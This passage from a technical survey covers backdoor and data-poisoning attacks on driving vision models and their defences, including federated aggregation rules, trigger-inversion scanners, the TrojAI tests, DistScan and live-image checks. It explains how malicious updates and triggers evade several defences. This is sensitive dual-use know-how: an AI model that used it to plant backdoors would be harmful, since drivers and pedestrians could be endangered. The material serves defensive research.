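In an invented round, five fleets send updates for a model with only two weights. The second weight responds to white patches on a sign. A northern fleet's update raises this weight so that the model still recognises stop signs half covered in snow. The attacker's trigger is a white sticker, so the attacker wants the same weight to be strongly negative. The server clips updates at length 5 and allows for one malicious client, so each score uses two neighbours.

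| Fleet | Update | Krum score | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 2 | 4.0 | (4, 0) |
| B | (4, 1) | 3 | 4.1 | (4, 1) |
| C | (5, 0) | 3 | 5.0 | (5, 0) |
| Northern | (3, 4) | 27 | 5.0 | (3, 4) |
| Malicious | (6, −8) | 133 | 10.0 | (3, −4) |

The four honest updates average (4, 1.25), but a plain average of all five is (4.4, −0.6). Krum picks fleet A's update, (4, 0). Clipping without noise gives (3.8, 0.2), and trimmed mean gives (4.33, 0.33) if it drops one value at each end. All three weaken the attack, but they also lose most of what the northern fleet learned about snow. Multi-Krum recovers the honest average exactly if it keeps the best four updates, but if it keeps only three, it drops the northern fleet's update.

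FLTrust compares the clients with trusted data. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to get a reference update $u_0$. It weights each client by how closely the client's update points in the same direction, and rescales every update to the reference's length:

$$t_i=\max\!\Big(0,\frac{u_i\cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\Big),\qquad G^{t+1}=G^{t}+\frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i$$

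If the server's images contain no snow and its reference is (4, 0), the northern fleet and the attacker both get a weight of 0.6. If the images include some snow and the reference is (4, 1), the fleet's weight rises to 0.78 and the attacker's falls to 0.39. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that keeping a clean dataset on the server conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, but a carmaker could record one with its own test cars.

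FLAME combines several of these ideas. It groups the updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise.

### Why a malicious update can look normal

Krum and trimmed mean work best against clients that try to ruin the model's overall performance, because those clients have to move the model in a different direction from honest updates. A backdoor attacker also trains on correctly labelled images, so much of the malicious update improves the model at its ordinary task. The rest can be small enough to look like the effect of unusual data.

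If the attacker in the example submits (4.5, −0.5) instead, the malicious update lies between those of fleets A and C, so its Krum score is 1.0, while their scores are 1.5. Krum selects the malicious update and ignores the others, so averaging doesn't dilute it. Sixteen such rounds would bring the second weight to −8, which was enough for a working backdoor in the logistic example.

An attacker has more room to hide changes in a real model. A change of 0.001 in one weight is inconspicuous, but the same change in each of 11 million weights moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 3.3. Fenaux and colleagues exploited this against a defence that takes the median of each weight.

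The benchmark by Dao and colleagues tests these rules against attackers who don't know which one the server uses. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. In the repeated attacks, malicious clients poisoned the model whenever the server selected them, while in the scaled attack they all sent enlarged updates in one round.

| Defence | Fixed trigger, repeated (%) | A3FL, repeated (%) | IBA, repeated (%) | Fixed trigger, scaled once (%) |
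|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 60.5 | 100.0 | – |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 | – |

Trimmed mean and clipping stopped the scaled updates but not the patient attackers. Krum was vulnerable to the scaled updates instead. Dao and colleagues explain that these updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which distorted Krum's neighbour scores. The researchers told Multi-Krum how many updates were malicious in each round, which a real server would not know.

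Trimmed mean did worse against the fixed trigger than no defence did. The server's step size may be partly responsible, because the backdoor also faded after 20 rounds, much sooner than under plain averaging.

FLAME's detection results are the clearest sign that malicious updates can look ordinary. Only 4.1% of the updates it flagged in the fixed-trigger test were malicious. Those rounds averaged about 1.5 malicious updates out of ten, so random flagging would have been right about 15% of the time.

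Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) obtained nearly the reverse ranking in *Defending the Edge*, also using CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. A simple fixed trigger succeeded 12.5% of the time against FLAME and 88.4% against Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum had extra information in the benchmark, which may explain part of the disagreement, but not the results for FLAME. Neither ranking is a safe guide, so a carmaker would have to test these rules on its own system.

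### Attackers who know the rule

Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the server's rule and settings and sees all the honest updates before submitting their own. Few real attackers could learn this much, but a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

Their theory depends on one quantity, the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detection and clipping stop attacks with $\delta$ above some value $\delta_1$. Fine-tuning the combined model on clean images removes backdoors with $\delta$ below another value, $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both therefore needs

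$$\delta_2<\delta<\delta_1$$

and if $\delta_2\geq\delta_1$, no such attack exists. The researchers conjecture that some pairs of defences achieve this, and they support the conjecture with experiments rather than a proof.

They tested each rule alone and then with fine-tuning, using 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. Two of the rules are new here. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates closest to the others on three distance measures. Median of means averages the updates in random groups, then takes the median of those averages. The last two columns describe the combined defence when it broke, or with eight malicious clients if it didn't break.

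| Server's rule | Clients needed to break it alone | Clients needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning (%) | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

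Fine-tuning alone also failed against one malicious client. The combinations are an improvement, but Fenaux and colleagues call the first three "undefeated" because attack success stayed below 50%. A car that misread one in three triggered stop signs would still be dangerous. The three combinations also reduced clean accuracy to 5 to 10 points below the 84.6% that an undefended model reached with the same number of attackers. The fine-tuning used 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data.

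The theory also assumes that a backdoor close to the honest updates is easy to remove, which isn't always true. Jin and colleagues designed their vision-encoder backdoor to keep the weights close to the original and to survive full fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues' attackers aimed to get as far from the honest updates as the server's rule allowed, and did not look for nearby changes that would survive fine-tuning. However, Neurotoxin, which targets rarely changed weights, failed against all three combinations, with success rates below 4%.

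### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

FeRA, a defence by Obioma and colleagues, checks both the behaviour and the weights of each client's model. They observed that learning a trigger tends to make a model's internal features change more uniformly from image to image. The server runs each client's model on 64 images and compares its features with those of the shared model. One filter flags clients whose features vary unusually little and whose weights also look suspicious in two respects. Another flags clients whose features vary far more than usual, a sign of scaled updates. The server then gives flagged updates a tenth of their normal weight.

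On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, FeRA cut the average success rate of six attacks from 92.8% to 2.2%. IBA, which beat every defence in the table from Dao and colleagues' benchmark, had a 5.1% success rate against FeRA. FeRA also worked with only ten clients that all took part in every round, as companies in a small group might. In that setting, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with evenly divided data and 1.9% with unevenly divided data, compared with 14–22% for FLTrust and FLAME.

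Obioma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and disguised the size, direction and timing of the malicious updates. The attack succeeded 10.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on four other datasets. None of these disguises imitates the natural variation in features that FeRA's main filter relies on. Another attack, Anticipate, does add variation and succeeded 95.5% of the time against that filter alone. Adding the filter for scaled updates reduced this to 1.8%. The study does not establish whether an attacker could produce normal variation without producing too much.

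FAROS tries to make small differences between updates more visible. After normalising the updates, it transforms each entry $g$ into

$$\operatorname{sign}(g)\,\lvert g\rvert^{\varphi}$$

which makes large entries stand out from small ones when $\varphi$ is greater than 1. The server chooses a high $\varphi$ when the updates lie close together, since attackers may be hiding among them, and a lower one when they are spread out. It then averages a core group of the most similar updates and keeps only the clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction as that average.

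On CIFAR-10, FAROS held three attacks to success rates between 0.5% and 3.4%, with clean accuracy of 85–86%. The size of its lead over Scope, the defence it builds on, is uncertain because some of the published figures conflict. For an attack that uses rare images, the results table gives 2.67% for FAROS and 5.12% for Scope, but the accompanying text gives 4.67% for FAROS. One of the attacks disguises its updates in a general way, but Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew how FAROS chooses $\varphi$ and could spread out the malicious clients' updates to lower it.

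In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (March 2026) tested FedBBA, a game-theoretic defence, on German and Belgian traffic signs, the test images most relevant to driving. They used 300 clients, and up to 30% of those taking part were malicious. The server searches for a direction along which a few updates lie far from the rest. It combines the result with each client's reputation from earlier rounds to set that client's weight.

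The game is between a server that chooses how harshly to punish suspicious updates and an attacker who chooses what share $\rho$ of its images to poison. In simplified form, the attacker's gain is proportional to

$$\rho\,(R+\theta-\lambda\rho)$$

where $R$ is the client's reputation, $\theta$ a constant and $\lambda$ the severity of the punishment. Poisoning more images strengthens the backdoor but reduces the client's weight, so the best choice is $\rho=(R+\theta)/2\lambda$, or 1 if that is smaller. With $R=\theta=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the attacker does best by poisoning half its images. That is hardly a strict limit, as the malicious clients in Garg and colleagues' study poisoned only 30%.

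With FedBBA, the basic attack succeeded on 10.8% of triggered German signs and 1.1% of Belgian ones after 100 rounds, compared with 42–57% under two rival defences. In a separate test on the German signs, the researchers varied how the server computes reputation. Attack success was 16% at the setting they chose and ranged up to 45% at others with no clear pattern, so results probably vary considerably between runs. Wehbi and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to the defence only by choosing how many images to poison. They did not test one who shapes the update to avoid standing out.

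### The cost to unusual honest clients

A server that discards outliers tends to discard updates from vehicles in rare climates or on rare roads, as Krum did with the northern fleet's updates. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this harm. If 2% of a carmaker's test images show snow and the error rate on them rises from 5% to 25%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

Obioma and colleagues' defence, FeRA, reduces the damage by shrinking suspicious updates instead of dropping them. On evenly divided data with no attack, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. On very uneven data under attack, its accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 88.3% for a server without a defence. They attribute most of this gap to the difficulty of learning from uneven data, but the undefended server trained on data divided the same way, so the defence is a more likely cause. In their most uneven setting,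 FeRA also let three attacks succeed 13–19% of the time, so it can fail to stop attackers in the same conditions in which it harms honest clients most.

Comparing fleets only with others from similar regions would be fairer, but it leaves fewer clients in each comparison. Krum needs at least five updates to tolerate one malicious client, and a carmaker may not have five fleets that drive through Arctic winters. Adding snow images to the server's trusted data avoids this problem if the carmaker knows which conditions are missing.

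### Guarantees

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, even if the attacker knows the defence. CRFL, from 2021, is the best-known example in federated learning. According to Dao and colleagues, it clips the combined model's weights and adds noise during training. To classify an image, CRFL takes a vote among many noisy copies of the finished model.

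A simplified calculation shows what such a vote can guarantee. Suppose that without an attack, a share $p$ of the noisy copies would classify a particular image correctly, and that the noise on each weight has standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attack moves the noise-free model by a distance $d$, the share of correct copies is still at least

$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The majority therefore stays correct as long as $d<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is $2.33\,\sigma$ for $p=99\%$. CRFL's actual bound converts this kind of limit into conditions on the attack, such as the number of malicious clients, the share of their data that they poison and the strength of the trigger. Its proof assumes a convex loss function, which deep vision networks don't have.

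The guarantee covers only small changes because the noise affects every weight. In a model with 11 million weights, the noise moves each copy by about $3{,}300\,\sigma$, some 1,400 times the largest shift the vote can tolerate at $p=99\%$. More noise would cover larger attacks but would also damage the model. Hu and colleagues' results for Weak-DP, which clips updates and adds noise without a guarantee, give a rough idea of the damage. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 4 to 16 points lower than that of plain averaging, and attacks still succeeded 16–25% of the time.

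### Working with secure aggregation

Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and the newer detectors all require access to individual updates or client models, which secure aggregation hides from the server. A carmaker that wants both privacy and protection has to compromise on one or find a check that works on the sum of the updates.

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) checks only the combined model. In each round, the server sends the new model and a series of earlier ones to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client uses its own images to measure how the error rate for every class changed from one model to the next. If the latest change is inconsistent with earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

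The number of votes required to reject a model has to allow for malicious clients, which can lie, and honest ones, which can misjudge a model because their own data is unusual. Suppose two of the ten voters are malicious and two honest voters are mistaken. A threshold of five or six then works, because the four wrong votes can't reject a good model and the six correct ones can reject a bad one. With three malicious voters and two mistaken ones, the votes split five to five, so any threshold low enough to reject a bad model also lets the wrong votes reject a good one.

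BaFFLe detected every poisoned model on CIFAR-10 when it used 20 earlier changes and a threshold of five votes, with the server voting alongside the clients. It wrongly rejected 3–4% of good models. With only ten earlier changes, it missed every attack on handwritten characters. Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and checked their models on their own data before submitting them. When only clients voted, BaFFLe missed 11% of these attacks under one division of the data and none under two others. Adding the server's vote eliminated the misses.

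However, each attack was a sudden model replacement by one client. A backdoor that builds up over many rounds would change the error rates less in each round. The attacks were also fairly noticeable, since the one on handwritten characters mislabelled an entire class. A physical trigger that never appears in the voters' images might leave their error rates almost unchanged.

Clipping can also work with secure aggregation. Fenaux and colleagues note that clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update is within the length limit without revealing anything else about it. The server can then fine-tune the combined model, which doesn't require seeing individual updates either. In their tests, it took four malicious clients out of 20 to break clipping combined with fine-tuning, compared with one for clipping alone. The more resistant combinations all require the server to see each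 update.

Obioma and colleagues suggest running FeRA's feature extraction in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read. The carmaker then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. A server could also add up updates in small groups and compare the totals, but these would hide individual updates less well than one large sum. A malicious update in a group of ten would also be harder to spot than on its own, because it would make up only a tenth of the average.

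### Identity, attestation and rollback

The server's calculations work only if malicious clients remain a minority, which carmakers have to ensure by other means. If vehicles identify themselves with hardware keys, the server can limit each vehicle to one update per round. The keys also give a reputation system a stable identity to track. Without one, an attacker whose client had lost its reputation could register again.

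Attestation extends the check to the training software. A secure chip in the vehicle signs a statement of which training program is running, and the server rejects updates from modified versions. If the hardware is not compromised, the attacker can no longer scale or reshape an update, but can still feed poisoned images to the genuine program. Those images may be enough to plant a backdoor, as they were for the single client in Zhu and colleagues' traffic-sign test.

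A staged release sends a new model to a small share of the fleet first. This is unlikely to expose a backdoor with a rare trigger, but it limits the damage if someone discovers the backdoor during the first stage. With a million cars and a first stage of 1%, only 10,000 would have the backdoored model.

Rollback replaces a bad model with an earlier one. Last week's version doesn't help if a malicious client has been building the backdoor for two months. The carmaker needs a version from before that client first took part, and a record of which clients contributed to each round. Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server can still record who took part.

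## Checking training data, finished models and live images

A developer that trains its own model can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model and in the images the car's cameras later capture, and can try to repair a model that looks suspicious. A carmaker that buys a finished model never sees the training data and has to start with the model. Most of the available methods began as defences for classifiers, and many depend on each image having exactly one class.

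### Records, audits and outliers

A provenance record lists, for every image, the vehicle and camera that recorded it, who annotated it, and a hash of the file taken on arrival. If a reviewer later finds a falsified annotation, the developer can use the record to find everything else from the same source and retrain without it. The record doesn't detect poisoning, because a dishonest supplier can deliver poisoned images with complete and accurate documentation. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing with model checks, filtering of live inputs and continuous monitoring.

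Annotation audits work better when reviewers sample from suspicious images rather than from the whole dataset. If a supplier delivers 100,000 street photographs and has deleted a pedestrian's box in 500 of them, a random sample of 300 would contain only one or two poisoned images. As with lane annotations, the developer could instead run a detector trained on another supplier's data and set aside every image in which it finds a person with no annotated box. If that happens in 90% of the poisoned images and 4% of the clean ones, a sample of 300 from the images set aside would contain about 30 poisoned images. Reviewers who see 30 unannotated pedestrians next to the same unusual object could probably identify the trigger too. At the same stage, the developer can check for images whose content changes when software shrinks them.

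An audit can't expose a clean-label attack. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry introduced in 2018, look for outliers in a model's internal features instead. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data and records the features $h_i$ (the activations of a late layer) for every image $i$ annotated with one class. The next step is to subtract the class average $\mu$ and find the direction $v$ in which the features vary most. Each image then gets the score

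$$s_i=\big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the developer discards the images with the highest scores and trains again from fresh weights. Poisoned images share a trigger feature that the rest of the class lacks, so they should lie together at one end of $v$.

This works only if the trigger causes more variation than anything else in the class. Suppose the attacker has poisoned a share $q$ of the class and the trigger shifts an image's features by a distance $d$. If ordinary images have variance $\sigma^2$ in that direction, the total variance is

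$$\sigma^2+q(1-q)\,d^2$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $d=10$, this variance is 5.75 when the attacker poisons 5% of the class and 1.5 when they poison 0.5%. If the difference between day and night produces a variance of 3 in another direction, the method finds the poisoned images at 5%. At 0.5%, it ranks the images by time of day, and the developer may throw away good night-time pictures.

The first step, grouping images by class, doesn't suit object detection because one street photograph can contain cars, people and signs. A developer can instead compute features for each annotated box and group the boxes by class, which could expose stop signs that an attacker has relabelled as speed limits. But a pedestrian whose box the attacker has deleted belongs to no group, and lane annotations have no classes. In federated learning, the server's operator has to filter client updates instead of training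 images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If only the finished model is available, a tester can try to work out what its trigger would look like. This is called trigger inversion, and Neural Cleanse (2019) is the classic version for classifiers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes it as a search for the smallest change that consistently produces a chosen misclassification. For a target class $t$ and a set of clean images $x$, the tester solves

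$$\min_{m,\,r}\;\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot r\big),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $r$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The first term rewards patterns that turn every image into class $t$, and the second penalises large masks.

The tester repeats the search for every class. Making a clean model read an arbitrary sign as "yield" should take a large patch, but a small one is enough in a backdoored model if "yield" is the attacker's target class. Suppose the smallest masks for seven classes cover 92, 88, 101, 95, 97, 90 and 14 pixels. The median is 92, and the median distance from it is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, the usual conversion to a standard deviation, to get a unit of about 5.9 pixels. It flags any class whose mask is more than two units below the median, which here is only the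 last class, at 13 units below.

The calculation assumes a small trigger that looks much the same in every image. Reese and colleagues also used triggers that change the colour of the whole image, so no small mask exists for them. Scattered mud, or an umbrella held above a person, would be difficult for the same reason.

Gradient descent also works only if a nearly correct guess at the trigger has some effect, because otherwise the gradient doesn't show how to improve the guess. Ordinary backdoors meet this condition because they tolerate small changes to the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that removes this tolerance and so evades gradient-based inversion.

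### Inversion for object detectors

The search is much larger for a detector. A backdoor might turn any class into any other, which gives 6,320 combinations for COCO's 80 classes. The tester also has to guess where the trigger goes and which of the thousands of candidate boxes it affects. According to Reese and colleagues, scanners built for classifiers took an average of 50 hours per detector. Gradient descent also can't work through non-maximum suppression (NMS), because NMS either keeps or deletes each box.

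*ODSCAN*, a scanner designed for detectors, avoids the NMS problem by searching the raw predictions. It first uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of victim and target classes that look most vulnerable. For each pair, it places a trial patch on or near a victim object and adjusts it for a few steps to push all the candidate boxes towards the target class. It then drops the boxes that barely responded and continues with the rest. The patch can change shape but must remain a polygon. These shortcuts reduce the scan time to a few hundred seconds per model.

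Restricting the search to patches is reasonable for stickers on objects, but less so for the triggers that later researchers have used on roads, such as an arrangement of two objects. Attackers can also train a detector to respond only to an exact pattern, so a rough reconstruction of it has little effect.

### Reading the weights

A second approach examines the model's weights without running the model. Planting a backdoor changes the weights, so the tester computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The tester then trains a conventional classifier, such as a random forest, on statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored, so that it can distinguish the two.

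This method needs a collection of reference models with backdoors that resemble the one the tester is looking for. It works best on small models, because a backdoor in a large network can consist of tiny changes to the many weights that the network hardly needs for its task. Detection is easier if the supplier fine-tuned a public model, since the tester can subtract the public weights and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues point out that inversion, by contrast, did better on models trained from scratch.

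Weight analysis has a clear advantage for driving models because it doesn't depend on whether the output is a class, a box or a curve. A carmaker could in principle apply it to lane detectors, but someone would first have to train a large set of clean and backdoored detectors.

### The TrojAI tests

Researchers usually test a defence on backdoors they have made themselves. TrojAI, the programme covered by Reese and colleagues' final report, tested defences more strictly. The US agency IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and ran it in rounds, each with its own task and models. The US standards agency NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors.

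For each round, NIST published some of the models so that teams could develop detectors, and kept back a test set and a holdout set. Teams packaged their software in a sealed file, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. The teams got back scores and logs but never saw the test models, so they could not inspect them by hand. They could resubmit about twice a day and improve by trial and error, so NIST used the holdout set to check for overfitting. In some later rounds, NIST published only one clean and one backdoored model.

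Two rounds covered object detection, with 432 models in August 2022 and 486 in February 2023. Triggers deleted, added or moved bounding boxes, or changed their class. A trigger affected either one object or every object of a class in the image.

The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Trigger inversion scored 0.96 in the first round and 0.93 in the second, where the models came from more varied designs and datasets. Weight analysis scored only 0.75 in the second round, but 0.99 on small models that detect malware. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach of the programme, especially as models grew.

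The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a carmaker needs one to decide which models to flag. TrojAI originally scored the probabilities that the teams' software reported, but switched to the AUC because these were so badly calibrated. Calibration matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which corresponds roughly to an AUC of 0.96. In a test set where half the models have backdoors, nine out of ten alarms are real. If only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A carmaker with a single detector to check can investigate a false alarm, but a public model repository would have too many to investigate.

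### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Some came from natural backdoors, which are false shortcuts that clean models can learn. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts satellite pictures by type of site. If most schools in the training data have a football pitch and few military bases do, an army could disguise a base as a school by building a pitch on it.

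To find out how strong such patterns can be, they computed patches that would cause a consistent error in the traffic-sign classifiers from one TrojAI round. The patches most like the programme's real triggers covered 5–15% of the sign. Some of the most effective ones on backdoored models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. After the researchers removed these, clean and backdoored models responded similarly. None of the remaining trigger-like patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

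They conclude that natural backdoors are a different, weaker kind of fault and did not distort the programme's results. The difference in strength may be smaller elsewhere, since TrojAI deliberately made its triggers reliable. According to the same report, patches on clean object detectors can succeed more than half the time, while the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from backdoored detectors often succeed only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also compares the confidence scores of the affected boxes. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (2025) likewise attributes false alarms to inversion methods that mistake adversarial noise for a trigger.

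Whether someone planted a fault matters less for road safety than for catching attackers. If an ordinary object makes a detector miss pedestrians 70% of the time, the carmaker has to fix the detector either way.

### DistScan

DistScan, a scanner that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, checks detectors for backdoors without looking for a trigger. It relies on the proportions of classes in a detector's raw predictions, which tend to be about the same as in its training data. Planting a backdoor disturbs those proportions, even on clean images.

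The tester runs the detector on a small set of clean images and collects its predictions before NMS. After discarding those with a confidence below 0.0005, the tester counts the rest by class. Write $B$ for the resulting class shares and $R$ for the class shares in the training annotations. DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(B,R)=\tfrac12\sum_c B_c\ln\frac{B_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c R_c\ln\frac{R_c}{M_c},\qquad M=\tfrac12(B+R)$$

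and flags the model if the result exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the training annotations are 70% cars, 20% people and 10% signs. A detector whose raw predictions are 68%, 21% and 11% has a divergence of 0.00025. One that predicts 50%, 40% and 10%, perhaps because an attacker has trained it to invent people, has a divergence of 0.025, a hundred times larger.

The images have to suit the detector. Wang and colleagues used random whole images for YOLOv5 because it is trained on whole images. For Faster R-CNN, they cropped ten objects of each class because its second stage is trained on regions around single objects.

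They tested 288 models, 18 for each combination of two detectors, two datasets and four conditions: no backdoor, the scene-wide attacks Sponge and Blinding, and BadDet's global misclassification. Each figure below is DistScan's accuracy in telling 18 backdoored models from 18 clean ones.

| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC (%) | Faster R-CNN, VOC (%) | YOLOv5, COCO (%) | Faster R-CNN, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
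| Sponge | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Blinding | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| Global misclassification | 100.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 |

The average is 96.99%. DistScan detected 204 of the 216 backdoored models and hardly ever flagged a clean one. ODSCAN, which looks for local triggers, passed every model as clean, in sharp contrast to its TrojAI scores. The other method compared, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024), looks for disagreement between the two stages of a two-stage detector. It was right 68.5% of the time on Faster R-CNN, compared with 95.8% for DistScan, and can't be used on YOLOv5.

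Several choices make the 96.99% figure optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. The same 18 clean YOLOv5 models produced one false alarm in the Blinding test on COCO and none in the Sponge test, so the thresholds also seem to have differed between attacks. A carmaker couldn't match the threshold to the attack this way, because it doesn't know which attack to expect. The researchers also included only backdoors that cut mAP below 5% on triggered images, so the test provides little evidence about weaker ones.

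The method's accuracy with Faster R-CNN depends heavily on its settings. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy on COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. Using whole images instead of crops lowered it on VOC from 96.3% to 67.6%. The confidence threshold had much less effect with YOLOv5.

In a separate calibration test, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold from clean models alone, which is closer to what a carmaker could do. The simplest such rule sets the threshold at the highest divergence among the clean models. With 18 clean models, the next clean model has a one in 19 chance (about 5%) of exceeding that threshold. But someone has to train those 18 models, and a carmaker able to do that could probably train its own detector instead of buying one.

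DistScan has more difficulty detecting the attacks most relevant to a car. The researchers tested it on 360 further models, which covered BadDet's three other attacks, all affecting single objects, and two more detector designs. DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for Zhang's method and 0.58 for ODSCAN. This lead is useful, but any threshold that kept false alarms rare would still miss many backdoored models.

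The class shares $R$ are another weak point, because a dishonest supplier who provides them can report whatever shares match the backdoored model's predictions. The tests used only existing attacks, whose designers had no reason to disguise the class mix. DistScan also needs the model's raw predictions, so it can't check a sealed product that outputs only final boxes. It can't check a lane detector either, which has no class mix to compare.

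### What no scanner can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor completely. The proof has two main results, each with its own assumptions.

One of them covers any classifier, but only if the tester can run the model without looking inside it. The attacker adds a routine that treats fine detail in the input as a message with a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest model. To find an input on which the two models differ, the tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. However, someone who opens the file may notice the extra routine. Reese and colleagues left such backdoors out of TrojAI because a buyer can compare a model's structure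 with the published design.

The stronger result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. But it covers only models with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of model the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions, and for another it is finding a sparse pattern in random noise.

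Modern object and lane detectors adjust all their layers during training, so the stronger result doesn't apply to them. Both constructions also require control of the training process. Neither suits a physical trigger, because each input needs its own precisely computed change.

The proofs don't cover ordinary poisoning, which leaves detectable traces, as the TrojAI scores show. But the proofs do mean that a clean scan can never certify that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude more hopefully from the same paper that it may be practical to neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it.

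### Checking live images

A car can also look for triggers while it drives. STRIP, an early method for classifiers, blends the incoming image with a series of clean ones and observes how much the predictions vary. If blend $j$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_{jc}$, the average entropy over $N$ blends is

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{jc}\log_2 p_{jc}$$

Blending a stop sign with another picture usually makes the model's prediction uncertain. If the model divides its probability evenly among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. But a strong trigger still produces "speed limit" whatever the other picture shows. If the model assigns 98% probability to that label in every blend and 2% to one other class, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, so STRIP rejects the image.

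STRIP relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. Some TrojAI triggers worked only on one class of sign, and blending in another picture can obscure both the sign and the trigger. With a detector, the blended-in picture also adds its own cars and people, so the boxes change for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If the trigger makes the detector miss a pedestrian, STRIP has no prediction for that pedestrian to check for steadiness.

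*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* describes TRACE, which is designed for these faults and needs only the detector's outputs. TRACE combines two tests of an image. The first changes the background. If the image contains a trigger, the confidence scores stay unusually steady, because the model relies more on the trigger than on the surroundings. The second adds extra objects to the foreground, which makes detections less steady in an image with a trigger than in a clean one. The paper reports a 30% improvement in AUC over earlier defences.

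The amount of computation TRACE needs is a problem on the road. If it used ten altered backgrounds and ten altered foregrounds, the car would have to run its detector 21 times per image, or 630 times a second for a camera with 30 frames a second. A carmaker could more easily run TRACE afterwards on recordings of sudden braking or near misses, where it might find a trigger that nobody noticed at the time.

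TrojAI's best results on live images came from SRI, one of its research teams, which trained a network to recognise how triggers affect a model's activations. The network compares the activations for a new image with those for 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and another corrects the activations so that the model can still give the right answer. On street-sign classifiers, the correcting version cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96%.

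SRI's network was trained on 288 other sign classifiers, half of which had patch triggers similar to those in the test, so it could perform much worse on an unfamiliar trigger. In a related experiment, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different domain.

Rejecting a suspicious image is also awkward for a moving car, which still has to do something in the next half-second. It could slow down or rely on radar for a moment, but an attacker who knew it might slow down could use the trigger just to make cars brake.

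### Repairing a model

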